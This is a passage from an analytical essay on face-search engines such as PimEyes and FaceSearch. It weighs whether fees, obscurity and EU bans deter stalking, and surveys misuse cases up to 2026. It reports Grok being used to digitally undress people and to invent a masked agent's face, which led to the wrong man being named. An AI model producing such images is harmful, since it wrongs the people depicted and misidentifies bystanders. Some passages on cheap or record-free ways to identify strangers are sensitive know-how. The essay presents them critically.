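Romance fraud is a better argument for searching the open web. The fraudster courts someone online under a false identity and then asks for money. If his picture is a still from a video call, for example, an ordinary reverse image search may have no copies to find, but face search might find other pictures of the same person under another name and in another country. That would be a good reason not to send the money. However, the check would fail if the face was generated by software, and a lookalike could cast suspicion on an honest suitor.

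It is hard to say how much fraud this prevents. Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org that PimEyes had got more than 10,000 images removed from other sites, 90 percent of them revenge porn, but he gave no figure for fraud. A technology executive told the *New York Times* that he regularly used PimEyes to unmask people who harassed him under false names.

These benefits create a difficulty for the opposing view. If $30 is trivial to a stalker, it should also be trivial to someone about to send a stranger $5,000, and both can use an existing engine. An assistant's refusal would then prevent little harm but also deny little benefit. The best answer is that the stalker knows what he wants and looks for a tool, whereas the fraud target trusts her suitor and may never think of checking. A free assistant could suggest it to her during a conversation. On this account, the barriers let through people who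 mean harm and stop those who don't know they need help. The argument is serious, but it depends on the barriers stopping many people with weak motives, as their defenders say they do.

### Available and used

Face search was already available to everyone in 2023, yet it went largely unused. PimEyes handled only 118,000 searches a day. An assistant with 300 million users would match that if about one user in 2,500 ran one search a day.

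Gobronidze's own account supports this. PimEyes once showed everyone what it found, and it lost customers when it put its results behind a paywall. He welcomed this because the site became "less attractive to some type of audience". He also claimed that stalkers don't buy the most expensive plan, because nobody will pay 370 euros a month for public information. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the "with or without PimEyes" claim, but they are weak evidence that the fee works. He didn't say how many people left or what they had been searching for, and he had just suspended 25 users of the most expensive plan for suspicious activity, which might have been stalking or only account sharing.

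People who hold the opposing view can concede that more people would search and still argue that the newcomers hardly matter. In the earlier invented example, a free assistant adds 294,000 opportunists to 10,000 determined abusers. If a determined abuser does 100 times as much harm as an opportunist, the newcomers raise total harm by 29 percent. If he does ten times as much, they nearly quadruple it. The increase stays below 5 percent only if he does almost 600 times as much. A ratio that large isn't absurd, since one search can end in a murder and another in an unwanted message, but it is a lot to assume.

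The calculation also treats the two groups as fixed, as Gobronidze does when he speaks of somebody who is already stalking. A man who notices a stranger on a train and can't learn her name will probably soon forget her. If he learns it in seconds, he can write to her, get no reply and take offence. The search would then have led to a lasting motive to harm her.

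## The case that a fee is the wrong kind of protection

Defenders and skeptics of small barriers disagree about how many people a fee stops. Other critics object that anyone who has the money and takes the trouble to pay can still get a result, whatever they plan to do with it.

Users deciding whether to pay don't have to weigh the harm to the person in the photograph. A fee therefore deters harmful searches more than harmless ones only if the harmful ones are worth less to the searcher. That may be true of an opportunist's search, but it isn't true of a stalker's. Income also affects who is deterred, so $30 may stop a student with a good reason to check on a landlord but not a well-paid man acting on a whim.

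Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people would look up somebody else if it were free. Of these, 780 are idly curious and do one unit of harm each, 200 have a good reason and do none, and 20 are determined abusers who do 50 units each. A fee turns away nine in ten of the first two groups and none of the abusers. Total harm falls from 1,780 units to 1,078, so the fee does protect people. But it also prevents 180 useful searches and raises the abusers' share of users from 2 percent to 17 percent.

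Paying more can also buy a more dangerous tool. In her September 2025 letter to PimEyes, Blackburn pointed out that one of its plans notifies subscribers when a new photo turns up, so a stalker who bought it wouldn't have to keep searching.

### What Cher Scarlett paid

Scarlett, the engineer whose explicit pictures still appeared after PimEyes approved her opt-out, had not heard of the site until Metz, a CNN reporter, sent her a link. Within minutes she had paid $30 for a month's access, according to Metz's article, *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten*. The results included pictures from numerous websites that showed her at 19, performing sexual acts she says she was coerced into.

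She moved to an $80 plan that let her keep images out of other people's results. She also had takedown requests sent to the websites, but she didn't own the copyright and the sites ignored the requests. In early April 2022 she bought the $300 plan. Metz describes it as a deeper search, which found more explicit pictures, while TRT World, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that she bought it to hide them. Either way, her new plan cost ten times as much as the one a stranger would have needed to find her.

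"The only reason I need PimEyes is because PimEyes exists," Scarlett said, and she called that extortion. Gobronidze rejected the accusation, saying that PimEyes also had a free tool for hiding images and had refunded the $299.99. He told Metz that the real problem was the people who had uploaded the photos.

He had a point, since PimEyes neither made nor published the pictures and Scarlett could have opted out without paying. But the link to the free form was in tiny grey letters on a black background at the bottom of the page, while PimEyes offered a paid plan to users who clicked on a picture. A company that sells both searching and hiding earns more if people overlook the free remedy, whether or not anyone intended that.

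To opt out through the free form, Scarlett also had to upload a clear picture of her face and an image of an identity document, while anyone searching for her had to prove nothing. Gobronidze said this was because PimEyes didn't want to amass a database of its users' photos and personal details. Blackburn asked why a company that checks identity for opt-outs doesn't do so for searches. Face verification, which is used to unlock phones, could in principle compare the searcher's face with the uploaded photo and block the search if they didn't match. That would screen searches by purpose much better than a fee does, but it would also stop people from checking a suspected fraudster.

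Scarlett's case is better evidence against charging people to hide their results than against charging people to search. An engine could charge for searches and still offer free removal through a prominent button. However, SWGfL's *Charging for NCII Takedown Services*, a statement from a British online safety charity, warns that a growing number of paid services target victims of intimate image abuse, often claiming to both find and remove the pictures. A search fee also burdens victims, because they need the links before they can ask a website to take anything down.

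### Grok's paywall

In January 2026 X restricted some of the image tools of its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers, after users had got it to undress people in photographs. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called this "the monetisation of abuse". A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had turned a feature for making unlawful images into "a premium service", according to *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* (Gold, 2026). Newstalk ZB reports that Thomas Regnier, the European Union's digital affairs spokesman, said that a subscription didn't change the fundamental issue and that the EU didn't want to see such images at all.

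Pickering conceded that the paywall might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability", but objected that the abuse would continue, that X would profit from it, and that tracing abusers helps little when so few are convicted. Other criticism concerned gaps in X's version of a paywall, which are not an argument against fees in general. Gold found that any user could still alter pictures through an edit button on X, and that Grok's own website and app still generated images for free. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky".

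The objection about profit would apply even to a paywall without gaps. If it stopped nine abusers in ten, X would still earn money from the tenth and have a reason to keep him as a customer. But a free service can also profit from abuse. Gold reports that at the height of the undressing, X's leaders boasted of some of the site's highest engagement ever.

The comparison with face search is imperfect. Undressing somebody without consent always wrongs them, so selling that service is unacceptable at any price. But a face search may wrong nobody, as when people look for their own pictures. The criticism applies best to searches for other people, which PimEyes' terms forbid but its customers can still make.

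### What a payment leaves behind

A fee may protect people even when the user is willing to pay it, because paying usually means giving a name. LBC noted that Grok's subscribers had to have their name and payment details on file. Someone willing to spend $30 may still worry that the police could identify them.

The record is useful only if the person searched for suspects a search, the police take an interest, and the company hands over the details. PimEyes' dealings with authorities give little confidence that it would. In a second letter, dated 31 October 2025, Blackburn (2025) quoted the company's claim that authorities had found no violations of data protection law after its "full cooperation". A week later, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and noted that the company didn't respond to enquiries.

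Blackburn also asked PimEyes how many accounts it had suspended for targeting officers, how much misuse it detected itself, and how it had cooperated with American or other authorities over the past year. The answers would help to show whether payment records ever lead to an abuser, but not how many people held back because they would leave a record.

A payment record doesn't deter people who act openly, such as Dominick Skinner, who has spoken publicly about his group's use of PimEyes to identify immigration officers. It also doesn't help identify people who get what they want before they pay. Clothoff, a website that makes fake nude images, offers the first one free and charges between $2 and $40 after that, according to CBS News, so someone with a single victim in mind may leave no payment record. PimEyes' free previews create a similar gap. User accounts on a free assistant would also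 create a record, although it is easier to open an account under a false name than to pay under one.

Authorities can also cut off a paid search engine's income. Matthias Marx, a German security researcher who found his own face in PimEyes in 2020, says the company processes subscriptions through a provider with a branch in the Netherlands. He argues European authorities could freeze money there even if they can't reach PimEyes itself. This may be the best argument for a fee, because a free engine run from the same place would have no subscription income to freeze.

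Clothoff's history suggests that the method works only partly. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that accounts on G2A, a large marketplace for video games, were collecting the site's payments under the guise of selling game content. G2A suspended the sellers and said it had referred accounts to legal authorities, but only after journalists had exposed the arrangement. The suspended accounts belonged to the people who took the money, not to the customers who had ordered the images.

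### Prohibition in Europe

A government can prohibit face search instead of pricing it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or from surveillance footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it covers only systems that collect faces indiscriminately from those sources, build or enlarge a face recognition database, and use AI to do so.

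PimEyes appears to be the kind of service the legislators had in mind, but the ban's condition about AI is open to dispute. Germany's government wants to let its federal police search for faces online, and its justice ministry maintains that the ban doesn't apply if no AI system does the scraping. Under that interpretation, a company could copy pictures with an ordinary crawler and measure the faces with a neural network afterwards. Clearview's system works in roughly that order, so the interpretation could exempt much of what the ban seems to target.

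Neither a ban nor a fee distinguishes between users by their purpose. A ban that worked would stop both a stalker and a woman checking on a suitor from using the tool. Its advantage over a fee is that a determined abuser couldn't get past it simply by paying.

For most of its first year and a half, the ban had no enforcer in Germany. In the summer of 2026 the government gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks. The agency can demand documents, inspect premises and order a service off the European market, and fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating.

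By then, Marx had spent years trying to use an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally forbids companies to process biometric data without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. He complained to the Hamburg authority on 31 July 2020. By August 2022, the authority was arguing that it could not enforce a decision, according to a case log kept by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that represented him. In October 2024, the authority asked for documents from four years earlier, according to PPC Land.

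The authority closed the case on 7 November 2025. It found that PimEyes should have answered Marx's requests to see and delete his data, but it only sent the company an "information letter". It said this was because PimEyes appeared to be based in Dubai. The company had also claimed addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize during the proceedings, and noyb complains in *No action taken against PimEyes* that the authority apparently never checked any of them.

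Marx sued the authority on 30 April 2026. His side says the authority could freeze PimEyes' European funds, order PimEyes' service providers to delete data, or proceed against Gobronidze personally. According to Ersen (2026), in *KI-Gesichtserkennung*, the authority replied that further steps against a company outside the EU were unlikely to succeed. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint, but that would not in itself close PimEyes. No ruling had been reported by autumn 2026.

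Clearview's record supports both sides. In January 2021 the same Hamburg authority ordered Clearview, which is also based outside the EU, to delete a complainant's biometric profile, according to EPIC's *Hamburg DPA Deems Clearview AI's Biometric Photo database Illegal* (2021). Italy and Greece later fined the company €20 million each, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million. Yet noyb accuses Clearview of ignoring European orders and has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Clearview does take some orders seriously. In its British appeal, it argued that deleting UK residents' data would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Hamburg therefore had reason to be pessimistic, but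 not to be certain that nothing would work.

### Whether an unenforced ban is only a barrier

The European ban in its present state hardly hinders anyone who wants to search for a face. PimEyes is still online, still sells subscriptions in Germany and describes itself as "GDPR Compliant". The ban has not made its searches more expensive or harder to carry out.

The ban matters more to companies deciding whether to offer face search. Most firms that could put it into a mass-market assistant have offices, bank accounts and millions of customers in Europe, so a fine of 7 percent of worldwide turnover is a serious threat to them, though a remote one to a business whose address keeps changing. The ban may therefore help keep face search from becoming free and widely known, even if it isn't enforced against PimEyes. The wording may leave a gap, because it covers building or expanding a database.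 The maker of an assistant could pay an offshore engine for results and argue that it had built nothing, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

This protection depends on large companies believing that the law could one day apply to them. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, supports Marx's lawsuit. In a statement for the club, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*, kantorkel (2026) argues that official inaction has made such services seem normal enough to serve as a model for legislation. The German government's plans would let police use outside suppliers, which could include PimEyes. If police used PimEyes, the state would be paying a company that one of its own regulators considers unlawful.

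## How high the barriers around face search are in 2026

Anyone in Germany can subscribe to PimEyes while regulators dispute whether it is lawful. In October 2026, a subscription costs 32.90 euros a month and allows up to 75 searches a day. But people can also search for a face without paying, so the price alone doesn't show which uses the fee prevents.

### What the fee pays for

According to *PimEyes*, an entry in Bellingcat's guide to investigative tools, visitors to the PimEyes site can run ten searches for free and see the matching faces, but can't open the pages they came from. The site's home page, *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, also promises subscribers "blur-free images", which suggests that PimEyes now blurs at least some free previews.

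The free previews may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a suitor's face appears elsewhere on the web, but someone who wants a stranger's name usually has to pay to see the pages where the photos appear. The fee therefore restricts face identification much more than searching.

PimEyes' competitors also charge for fuller results. FaceSearch, a newer site, offers two free searches without an account but reserves the full set of source links for paying customers, according to its home page, *Find a face from one photo*. Lenso.ai's *Pricing* lists plans that let customers unlock from 50 to 5,000 sources a month. FaceCheck.ID sells credits and, in *Find People Online by Photo*, promises buyers up to three times as many pictures per search.

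An opportunist on one of these sites can see that there is something to find before he has to decide whether to pay. That probably makes him more willing to pay than if he had seen the price first, though only the companies' sales figures could show by how much.

### A charge for starting

A month of PimEyes costs 32.90 euros, so a subscriber who runs ten searches pays 3.29 euros for each, and further searches within the daily limit add nothing to the bill. Using the full allowance for 30 days would allow 2,250 searches at about 1.5 cents each, though hardly anyone will do that. The fee may therefore deter someone who wants to identify one stranger once, but it barely limits a subscriber who wants to identify dozens.

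PimEyes has become cheaper for heavy users. In 2021, $29.99 a month bought 25 searches a day, according to a *Washington Post* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In November 2025, the company's *News & Updates* (2025) announced that the limit had risen to 75 "for the same price". Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* (2023), last updated in March 2026, still gives the price as $29.99, which is a little less in real terms because of inflation. People who check only their own faces have little use for 75 searches a day, so the higher limit mainly helps those who search for many faces, including professional investigators.

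The newer sites have cut the price much more for someone who wants a single name. FaceSearch's cheapest plan costs $5 a week. The table compares the plans, leaving out the "deep" searches that FaceSearch adds to each of its plans.

| Plan | Price | Searches | Cost per search at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PimEyes, 2021 | $29.99 a month | 25 a day | 4.0 cents |
| PimEyes, 2026 | $29.99 a month | 75 a day | 1.3 cents |
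| PimEyes in Germany, 2026 | €32.90 a month | 75 a day | 1.5 euro cents |
| FaceSearch Starter | $5 a week | 5 a week | $1.00 |
| FaceSearch Daily Pro | $20 a month | 25 a day | 2.7 cents |

FaceSearch's Starter plan costs about a sixth as much to start as PimEyes, although each search costs about 75 times as much. If small fees do deter opportunists, a low starting price like this weakens the effect most. The plan renews until the customer cancels, so someone who forgets pays about $22 a month. It is also unclear whether the two services' searches are comparable. FaceSearch advertises "millions of sources" and PimEyes more than ten billion images, but neither claim shows how often a search finds the right person.

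Some people get results without paying because a subscriber runs the search for them. The *Washington Post* found PimEyes subscribers on anonymous forums offering to search for any photo and post the results. At 75 searches a day, one subscription can serve many other people.

### When PimEyes began to charge

PimEyes was once free or nearly free. Its switch to a paid service was in principle a natural experiment, because researchers could compare how people used it before and after. If the fee is a strong barrier, use should have dropped when PimEyes introduced it.

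The change was gradual. PetaPixel's *This Creepy Face Search Engine Scours the Web for Photos of Anyone* (June 2020) describes a free service that required no registration and provided links to the matching photos. In the same month, Biometric Update's *Another facial recognition firm sees money in biometric mining* listed paid accounts at $9.99 for a day and $14.69 a month, with extras such as alerts for new photos. That summer, Laufer and Meineck found that the links required a subscription of 16 to 23 euros. By May 2021 the price was $29.99. If PetaPixel was right about the links, the cost of tracing a face to a web page rose from nothing to $30 in less than a year.

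The number of subscribers also grew over roughly the same period. The founders reported about 350 in 2020, and Gobronidze told The New York Times in May 2022 that there were tens of thousands. If that meant only 20,000, the number had grown about 57-fold.

Price may still be an obstacle. A paywall turns some free users into subscribers, and a count of subscribers leaves out everyone who gave up. Newspapers on two continents were also writing about PimEyes in those years, so its reach grew while its cost rose. Separating the two effects would take daily counts of searches, and of clicks through to the source pages, from before and after the change. Laufer and Meineck give no such counts, and Gobronidze has said only that the company lost some customers.

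### How much effort a search takes

Every search involves uploading a photo and sorting through the results. A first-time user also has to think of a suitable site and, to see the sources, open an account and pay. PimEyes promises results in under five seconds, so the user's own steps take nearly all the time. None of these steps is difficult, and Bellingcat rates PimEyes one out of five for difficulty.

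Similarweb's *Top 10 pimeyes.com Competitors* (2026) estimates that the average visit to PimEyes in May 2026 lasted five minutes and six seconds and covered nearly nine pages. The half-hour assumed earlier in pricing a search may therefore be too long, although the estimate leaves out time spent reading source pages on other websites. It also averages visits by people who glance at their own results with visits by people who are looking for someone else.

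Several of these steps come up only once. A subscriber already has an account and a payment method on file, and PimEyes does not make subscribers solve the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. So most of the friction, like the fee, comes with the first search. FaceSearch also has a phone app, so its users do not need to remember a web address.

The form of payment can be a bigger obstacle than the price. Bellingcat notes that PimEyes accepts cards, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, whereas FaceCheck.ID takes only cryptocurrency. This adds friction for opportunists, who may spend longer buying cryptocurrency than searching if they have never owned any. A determined abuser may prefer to pay that way, though, because he doesn't have to give the site a card in his own name, which weakens the deterrent of a payment record.

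### Four days of programming

I-XRAY, the system made by the Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, removed most of these steps. It used a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, which anyone could buy for a few hundred dollars. The glasses streamed video through Instagram to a computer, where a program picked out faces and submitted them to face search engines, including PimEyes. Once the system had a name, it searched public databases for a phone number, a home address and the names of relatives, then showed the results in an app on the wearer's phone.

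The students said the whole process took at most a minute and a half, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*. They told Henkel and Kremer (2024), in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, that the coding had taken four days. They then spent a month deciding whether to publish the video.

I-XRAY shows that most of the effort in face identification is clerical. The students who built it did that work once, so that later searches wouldn't require it. If they had released the program, other people could have searched just as easily without the four days of work. Instead, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab explains, they published advice on how people could remove themselves from the databases.

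The project still faced barriers because it depended on outside search engines. One of them, PimEyes, banned two accounts linked to the students and was investigating six more. Gobronidze told Biometric Update that anyone who wanted to do the same on a large scale would have to connect their own software directly to PimEyes, which the company doesn't allow. PimEyes sold that kind of access in 2020, so it has since made this barrier higher. But lenso.ai's plan for developers includes 1,000 to 5,000 automated requests a month, so an imitator whom PimEyes turned away could try there.

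The video also provides some rare evidence about reach. Within a month of its release, PimEyes received 53 requests to connect other software to its search engine, compared with seven in the whole previous year, according to Biometric Update. That is about 90 times the earlier monthly rate. The most likely reason is that many more people had heard of PimEyes. However, the numbers are small and come from the company. They also cover only people with the skill to build software, and nothing suggests that all 53 requests were made with bad intentions.

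Ardayfio defended the publicity by arguing that people who would abuse such technology are "several orders of magnitude" fewer than those who now know it exists. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that the video did more good than harm. If one in 10,000 of its 20 million views had led to an attempt at misuse, there would have been 2,000 attempts. Weighing the good against the harm also requires an estimate of how many viewers then removed their faces from the search results, and whether the removal worked.

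### How many people use face search

In 2022, Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org that he thought PimEyes had 86 subscribers in Germany and fewer than 15 in some other EU countries. He said about 150 people worldwide had the most expensive plan. But that year he also told The New York Times that PimEyes had tens of thousands of subscribers and that most visitors came from the United States and Europe.

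These claims are hard to reconcile. Eighty-six subscribers in Germany is about one per million inhabitants. At that rate, Europe and the United States together would have had roughly 1,100. For the United States to have 20,000 subscribers, its rate would have to be some 60 times the German one, which is a big gap even though an English-language site might well do better there. Gobronidze added "if I remember correctly" to the German figure, and he had a reason to make PimEyes sound small to a German news site that had criticised it for two years.

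The larger subscriber figure, 20,000, fits better with the 118,000 searches a day that the security company Malwarebytes reported in 2023. That is about six searches a day per subscriber. With 1,100 subscribers it would be 107, more than four times what the cheapest plan allowed in 2021. The low figure could still be right if people using the free previews ran most of the searches, but then the search count would be weak evidence of how many people go on to find a name.

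PimEyes claims both "500K+ users worldwide" and "millions of users" on its home page without defining a user, so its advertising doesn't establish how many people use it. Half a million users would be about one in 10,000 of the more than five billion people online. Even five million would be only about one in 1,000.

Outside estimates suggest that PimEyes is fairly prominent for a specialist website. Ahrefs' *Top pimeyes.com competitors & alternatives* estimated in mid-2025 that search engines sent PimEyes 1.2 million visits a month, compared with 1.5 million for TinEye. By May 2026, Similarweb ranked PimEyes the 8,200th most popular website in the world, ahead of TinEye at 10,623rd. These estimates come from marketing companies and measure different things from the 2023 search count, so they can't show how much use has grown since then.

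Not every visit to a face search site leads to a search. In New Zealand, an internal audit found that police staff had opened the PimEyes website almost 400 times before the force blocked it in May 2023. The police said too little data had been transferred for significant use to be plausible. They had an interest in saying so, but if they were right, those visits led to hardly any searches.

Traffic also doesn't show how many people have heard of face search and would think of it when they saw a stranger. Nguyen told Henkel and Kremer that, before the video, "almost nobody" he and Ardayfio spoke to knew what PimEyes was. If that was true among people who talked to two Harvard students about technology, awareness was probably even lower among the general public. But this is an impression from conversations held before the video. A representative survey would need to ask separately whether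 people know that such tools exist and whether they can name one, because someone who knows they exist but can't name one would have to find one first.

### New sites and new restrictions

Silverman attributed investigators' growing reliance on face search partly to its "increased availability". He selected nine services, so his survey doesn't show how many sites exist or how quickly new ones open. More sites give users more choice and put pressure on prices, as FaceSearch's $5 plan suggests, but they don't necessarily bring in many new users. Similarweb ranked lenso.ai about 24,000th, Eyematch 89,000th and FaceSeek 297,000th. PimEyes received about 70 percent of the search-engine visits that Ahrefs estimated for PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and lenso.ai together.

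Small sites can grow, though. Lenso.ai's share was only 67,000 visits a month, but 41,000 of those were a recent gain. FaceSearch gives search credits to both the customer who refers a friend and the friend, so its users have a reason to tell others about face search.

The newer sites are also more open about searching for other people. PimEyes tells users to search for their own faces, while FaceCheck.ID invites them to upload "a person of interest" and uses the slogan "Who's This Guy? Let's FaceCheck Him!" This removes a slight obstacle for people who would hesitate to tick a box falsely stating that a stranger's face is their own.

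PimEyes has added restrictions that users can't pay to remove. It blocks access from 27 countries, according to Henkel and Kremer, partly to stop governments from using it against dissidents. In 2025 it told Biometric Update that it had blocked more than 150 accounts after analysing their search patterns. That is less than 1 percent of its subscribers, even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, and the figure doesn't include abusers PimEyes failed to detect.

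The clearest restriction protects children. In October 2023 PimEyes began blocking searches for minors' faces, having already deleted 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for children, according to IAPP's *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches* (2023). Unlike the fee, the block applies to users regardless of how much they are willing to pay. Its accuracy is limited by how well the software estimates a person's age, and a year later PimEyes was still working to make its blocking of material involving children more accurate.

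FaceCheck.ID says it has trained its software not to index children's faces. If that works, a search of its index can't find them. But outsiders have to trust operators to keep such promises, and some of the services Silverman examined wouldn't disclose who owned them, while one operated from Iran.

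## Who misuses face search and how easily they are put off

A fee or an unfamiliar website reduces harm only if it deters people who would otherwise have caused it. Many of the people in the documented cases don't closely match either the opportunists that defenders of these barriers have in mind or the determined abusers that skeptics have in mind.

### The Dvach campaigns

FindFace, the service that Egor Tsvetkov used on the St Petersburg metro, became popular in March 2016, after a software engineer wrote about using it to trace two women who had once asked him to photograph them in the street. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) reports that on 9 April, three days after the media covered Tsvetkov's project, users of Dvach, an anonymous Russian forum, began using FindFace to identify women who appeared in pornography or on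 a prostitution website. They saved copies of the women's VKontakte pages in case the women deleted them, and messaged the women's relatives and friends about the discovery.

The participants claimed moral outrage, but they also complained that such women ignore men like them. Their grievance was against a whole class of women, so anyone whose face appeared in a video could become a victim. They went to more trouble than an opportunist would, but people in a campaign can share the work. One runs the search, another saves the page and a third writes to the family, so each faces little friction.

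FindFace had been open for about two months by then and had recently become much better known, so the episode supports the view that limited reach keeps misuse down. Tsvetkov meant his project partly as a warning, but according to Global Voices it seems to have inspired the campaign. The article doesn't give the price of a search, so the case offers little evidence about cost.

VKontakte blocked the campaign's group page after a complaint. FindFace's founder, Maxim Perlin, said he couldn't prevent such use but would help find those responsible. His company had received dozens of complaints about misuse, according to VentureBeat's *Face recognition app sparks controversy after its reportedly used to track women*.

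About two years later, the developer announced that it would withdraw its face matching from public use. The protection lasted only until February 2019, when people discovered FindClone, a new service that searched the same social network. Dvach users were soon looking for the same kinds of women again. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* reports that they swapped advice on whom to contact and on blackmail. This is much like the displacement that PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, predicted, although nobody counted the victims before, during and after the gap. Reach still mattered. In December 2019, a woman warning others on a forum for escorts wrote that most people hadn't yet heard of the new service.

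A Russian feminist went further, telling AlgorithmWatch that men who wanted to persecute such women could have found them ten years earlier without these tools. She had received death threats for defending the actresses in a pornographic film by a famous singer. Dvach users had exposed those actresses in 2020, apparently without face recognition. But a much-discussed film offers more clues to its actresses' identities than an anonymous clip does, so the women targeted in 2016 may have been much harder to find without face recognition.

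### Men who look up women they don't know

PimEyes subscribers ran searches for other users in threads on 4chan, another anonymous forum. Almost all the pictures in these threads showed girls and young women, according to Aaron DeVera, a security researcher quoted in the *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. Users had copied the pictures from social media and dating profiles or taken them secretly.

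In October 2020, somebody posted a collage in one of these threads showing a teacher's classroom, wedding announcement, driving licence and home address. The newspaper couldn't tell whether PimEyes had found all the photos, or even whether they all showed the same woman. The licence suggests that whoever made the collage had sources besides PimEyes. That person may have been a determined abuser, while the men who posted a picture and waited for an answer look more like opportunists.

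In Kashmir Hill's reporting for The New York Times, one man said he used PimEyes to find the real identities of actresses in pornographic films and to look for explicit photos of his Facebook friends. A New Statesman review of Hill's book mentions a man with a secret obsession with identifying such actresses. IAPP's *Facial recognition sites identify adult film actors* (2023) summarises a *Wired* article about a fan who learned some actresses' legal names and where they lived. All three accounts may describe the same man, in which case the evidence for this seemingly common type of misuse is a single confession.

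He is hard to classify because he kept searching for a long time, as a determined abuser would, but had no grudge, and the *Times* doesn't report that he contacted anyone. His searches still put women at risk, because he held information that they had tried to keep from men like him, and his Facebook friends had no way of knowing that he had looked them up.

### Volunteers with a cause

Some people use face search to expose what they consider wrongdoing. In July 2019 an anti-corruption project published the names and VKontakte profiles of Moscow riot police whom photographers had caught beating demonstrators. A researcher thought the project had used FindClone and a reverse image search. Several officers complained of threats, according to AlgorithmWatch, and within days another website claimed to name the demonstrators.

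Volunteers like these don't give up easily. Conor Nolan, a photo researcher in London, spent hours on PimEyes trying to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, and one of his first searches led to a suspect's old mug shot. He told the *Post* that the technology made him uncomfortable but that he would use it again. The activists who later used PimEyes to identify American immigration officers were also persistent.

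People with good intentions can also harm someone uninvolved. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social media users asked Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. They ran the result through a reverse image search and wrongly identified him as the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, tested how reliably faces unmasked by AI can be identified. They had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks from photos of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits using cosine similarity, the measure face search engines rely on. Two real photos of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photos of different people scored 0.04. The unmasked faces scored about 0.4. At a threshold that falsely matches strangers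 only once in a million comparisons, about half of the unmasked faces no longer matched the right senator. Even that threshold would produce about a thousand false matches in a collection of a billion faces.

The software had invented the lower half of the agent's face, and the sleuths treated the result as evidence. Few of them could have made a convincing reconstruction themselves, but a chatbot produced one on request.

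### What the record leaves out

The table sorts the main cases by motive, tool and harm. Its most obvious gap is the price people paid, which the sources seldom report.

| Case | Apparent motive | Tool and price | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvach, 2016 | Contempt for women in pornography | FindFace, price unclear | Messages to families and friends |
| Dvach, from 2019 | The same, plus grudges and curiosity | FindClone, $5 a month or free from another user | Exposure, with advice on blackmail |
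| Moscow, 2019 | Exposing police violence | Probably FindClone and a reverse image search | Threats to officers |
| 4chan, 2020 | Sexual interest in strangers | PimEyes, $30 a month or free from a subscriber | A teacher's address made public |
| Hill's interviewee, 2022 | Sexual curiosity | PimEyes, payment unclear | None known |
| United States, 2025 | Protest against immigration enforcement | PimEyes, payment unclear | At least 20 officers identified |
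| Minnesota, 2026 | Anger over a killing | Grok and a reverse image search, payment unclear | The wrong man named |

With the possible exception of the teacher's case, none of these clearly involves someone pursuing one person over a long period. Such people may not be rare among users, though, since most of these cases became known because the people involved published what they found. If a man looks up a colleague and tells nobody, she has nothing to report. A woman whose violent former partner turns up at her new address may never learn how he found it. PimEyes' evidence also disappears quickly, since its founders told Laufer and Meineck in 2020 that they deleted uploaded photos after 48 hours.

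Even public cases are poorly documented. The AI Incident Database's entry on FindFace, *Incident 315*, is based on a single report, although the company had received dozens of complaints.

When Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, complained to the ICO about PimEyes in 2022, it said the site enabled stalking "on a scale previously unimaginable". Its public statement lists people who could secretly use the service, including employers, university admissions officers and domestic abusers. The danger is plausible, but the statement doesn't name a victim or give evidence of how often the service has led to harm.

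Court cases should be better evidence, because investigators seize devices and read search histories. But cases that mention face search are hard to find, and prosecutors have convicted determined abusers who did not use it. The US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) concerns James Florence, a computer specialist in Massachusetts who harassed at least seven victims over about 16 years. Its opening list of his methods includes breaking into accounts, impersonating victims and spreading doctored nude pictures, but not face search.

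Florence had little need of face search. One victim had considered him a close friend for much of almost 20 years, and another had been in an intimate relationship with him. He searched Google for the second woman's name about 1,100 times, and a website that compiles personal data alerted him to changes in other victims' details. He was sentenced to nine years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Serial cyberstalker who terrorized women 16 years sentenced nine years prison*.

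Florence also made it easy for opportunists to join in. He published one woman's address and programmed chatbots to give it out, and strangers who had seen his posts sent her threats. They faced no cost or friction because he had already done the work for them.

Strangers can be determined too. Newstalk's *Woman who harassed victim on social media jailed for 22 months* describes a Miami student who became fixated on a woman she had seen on a pornography website in 2015. The student found the woman through social media and harassed her until she considered suicide.

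### Partners who use what they have

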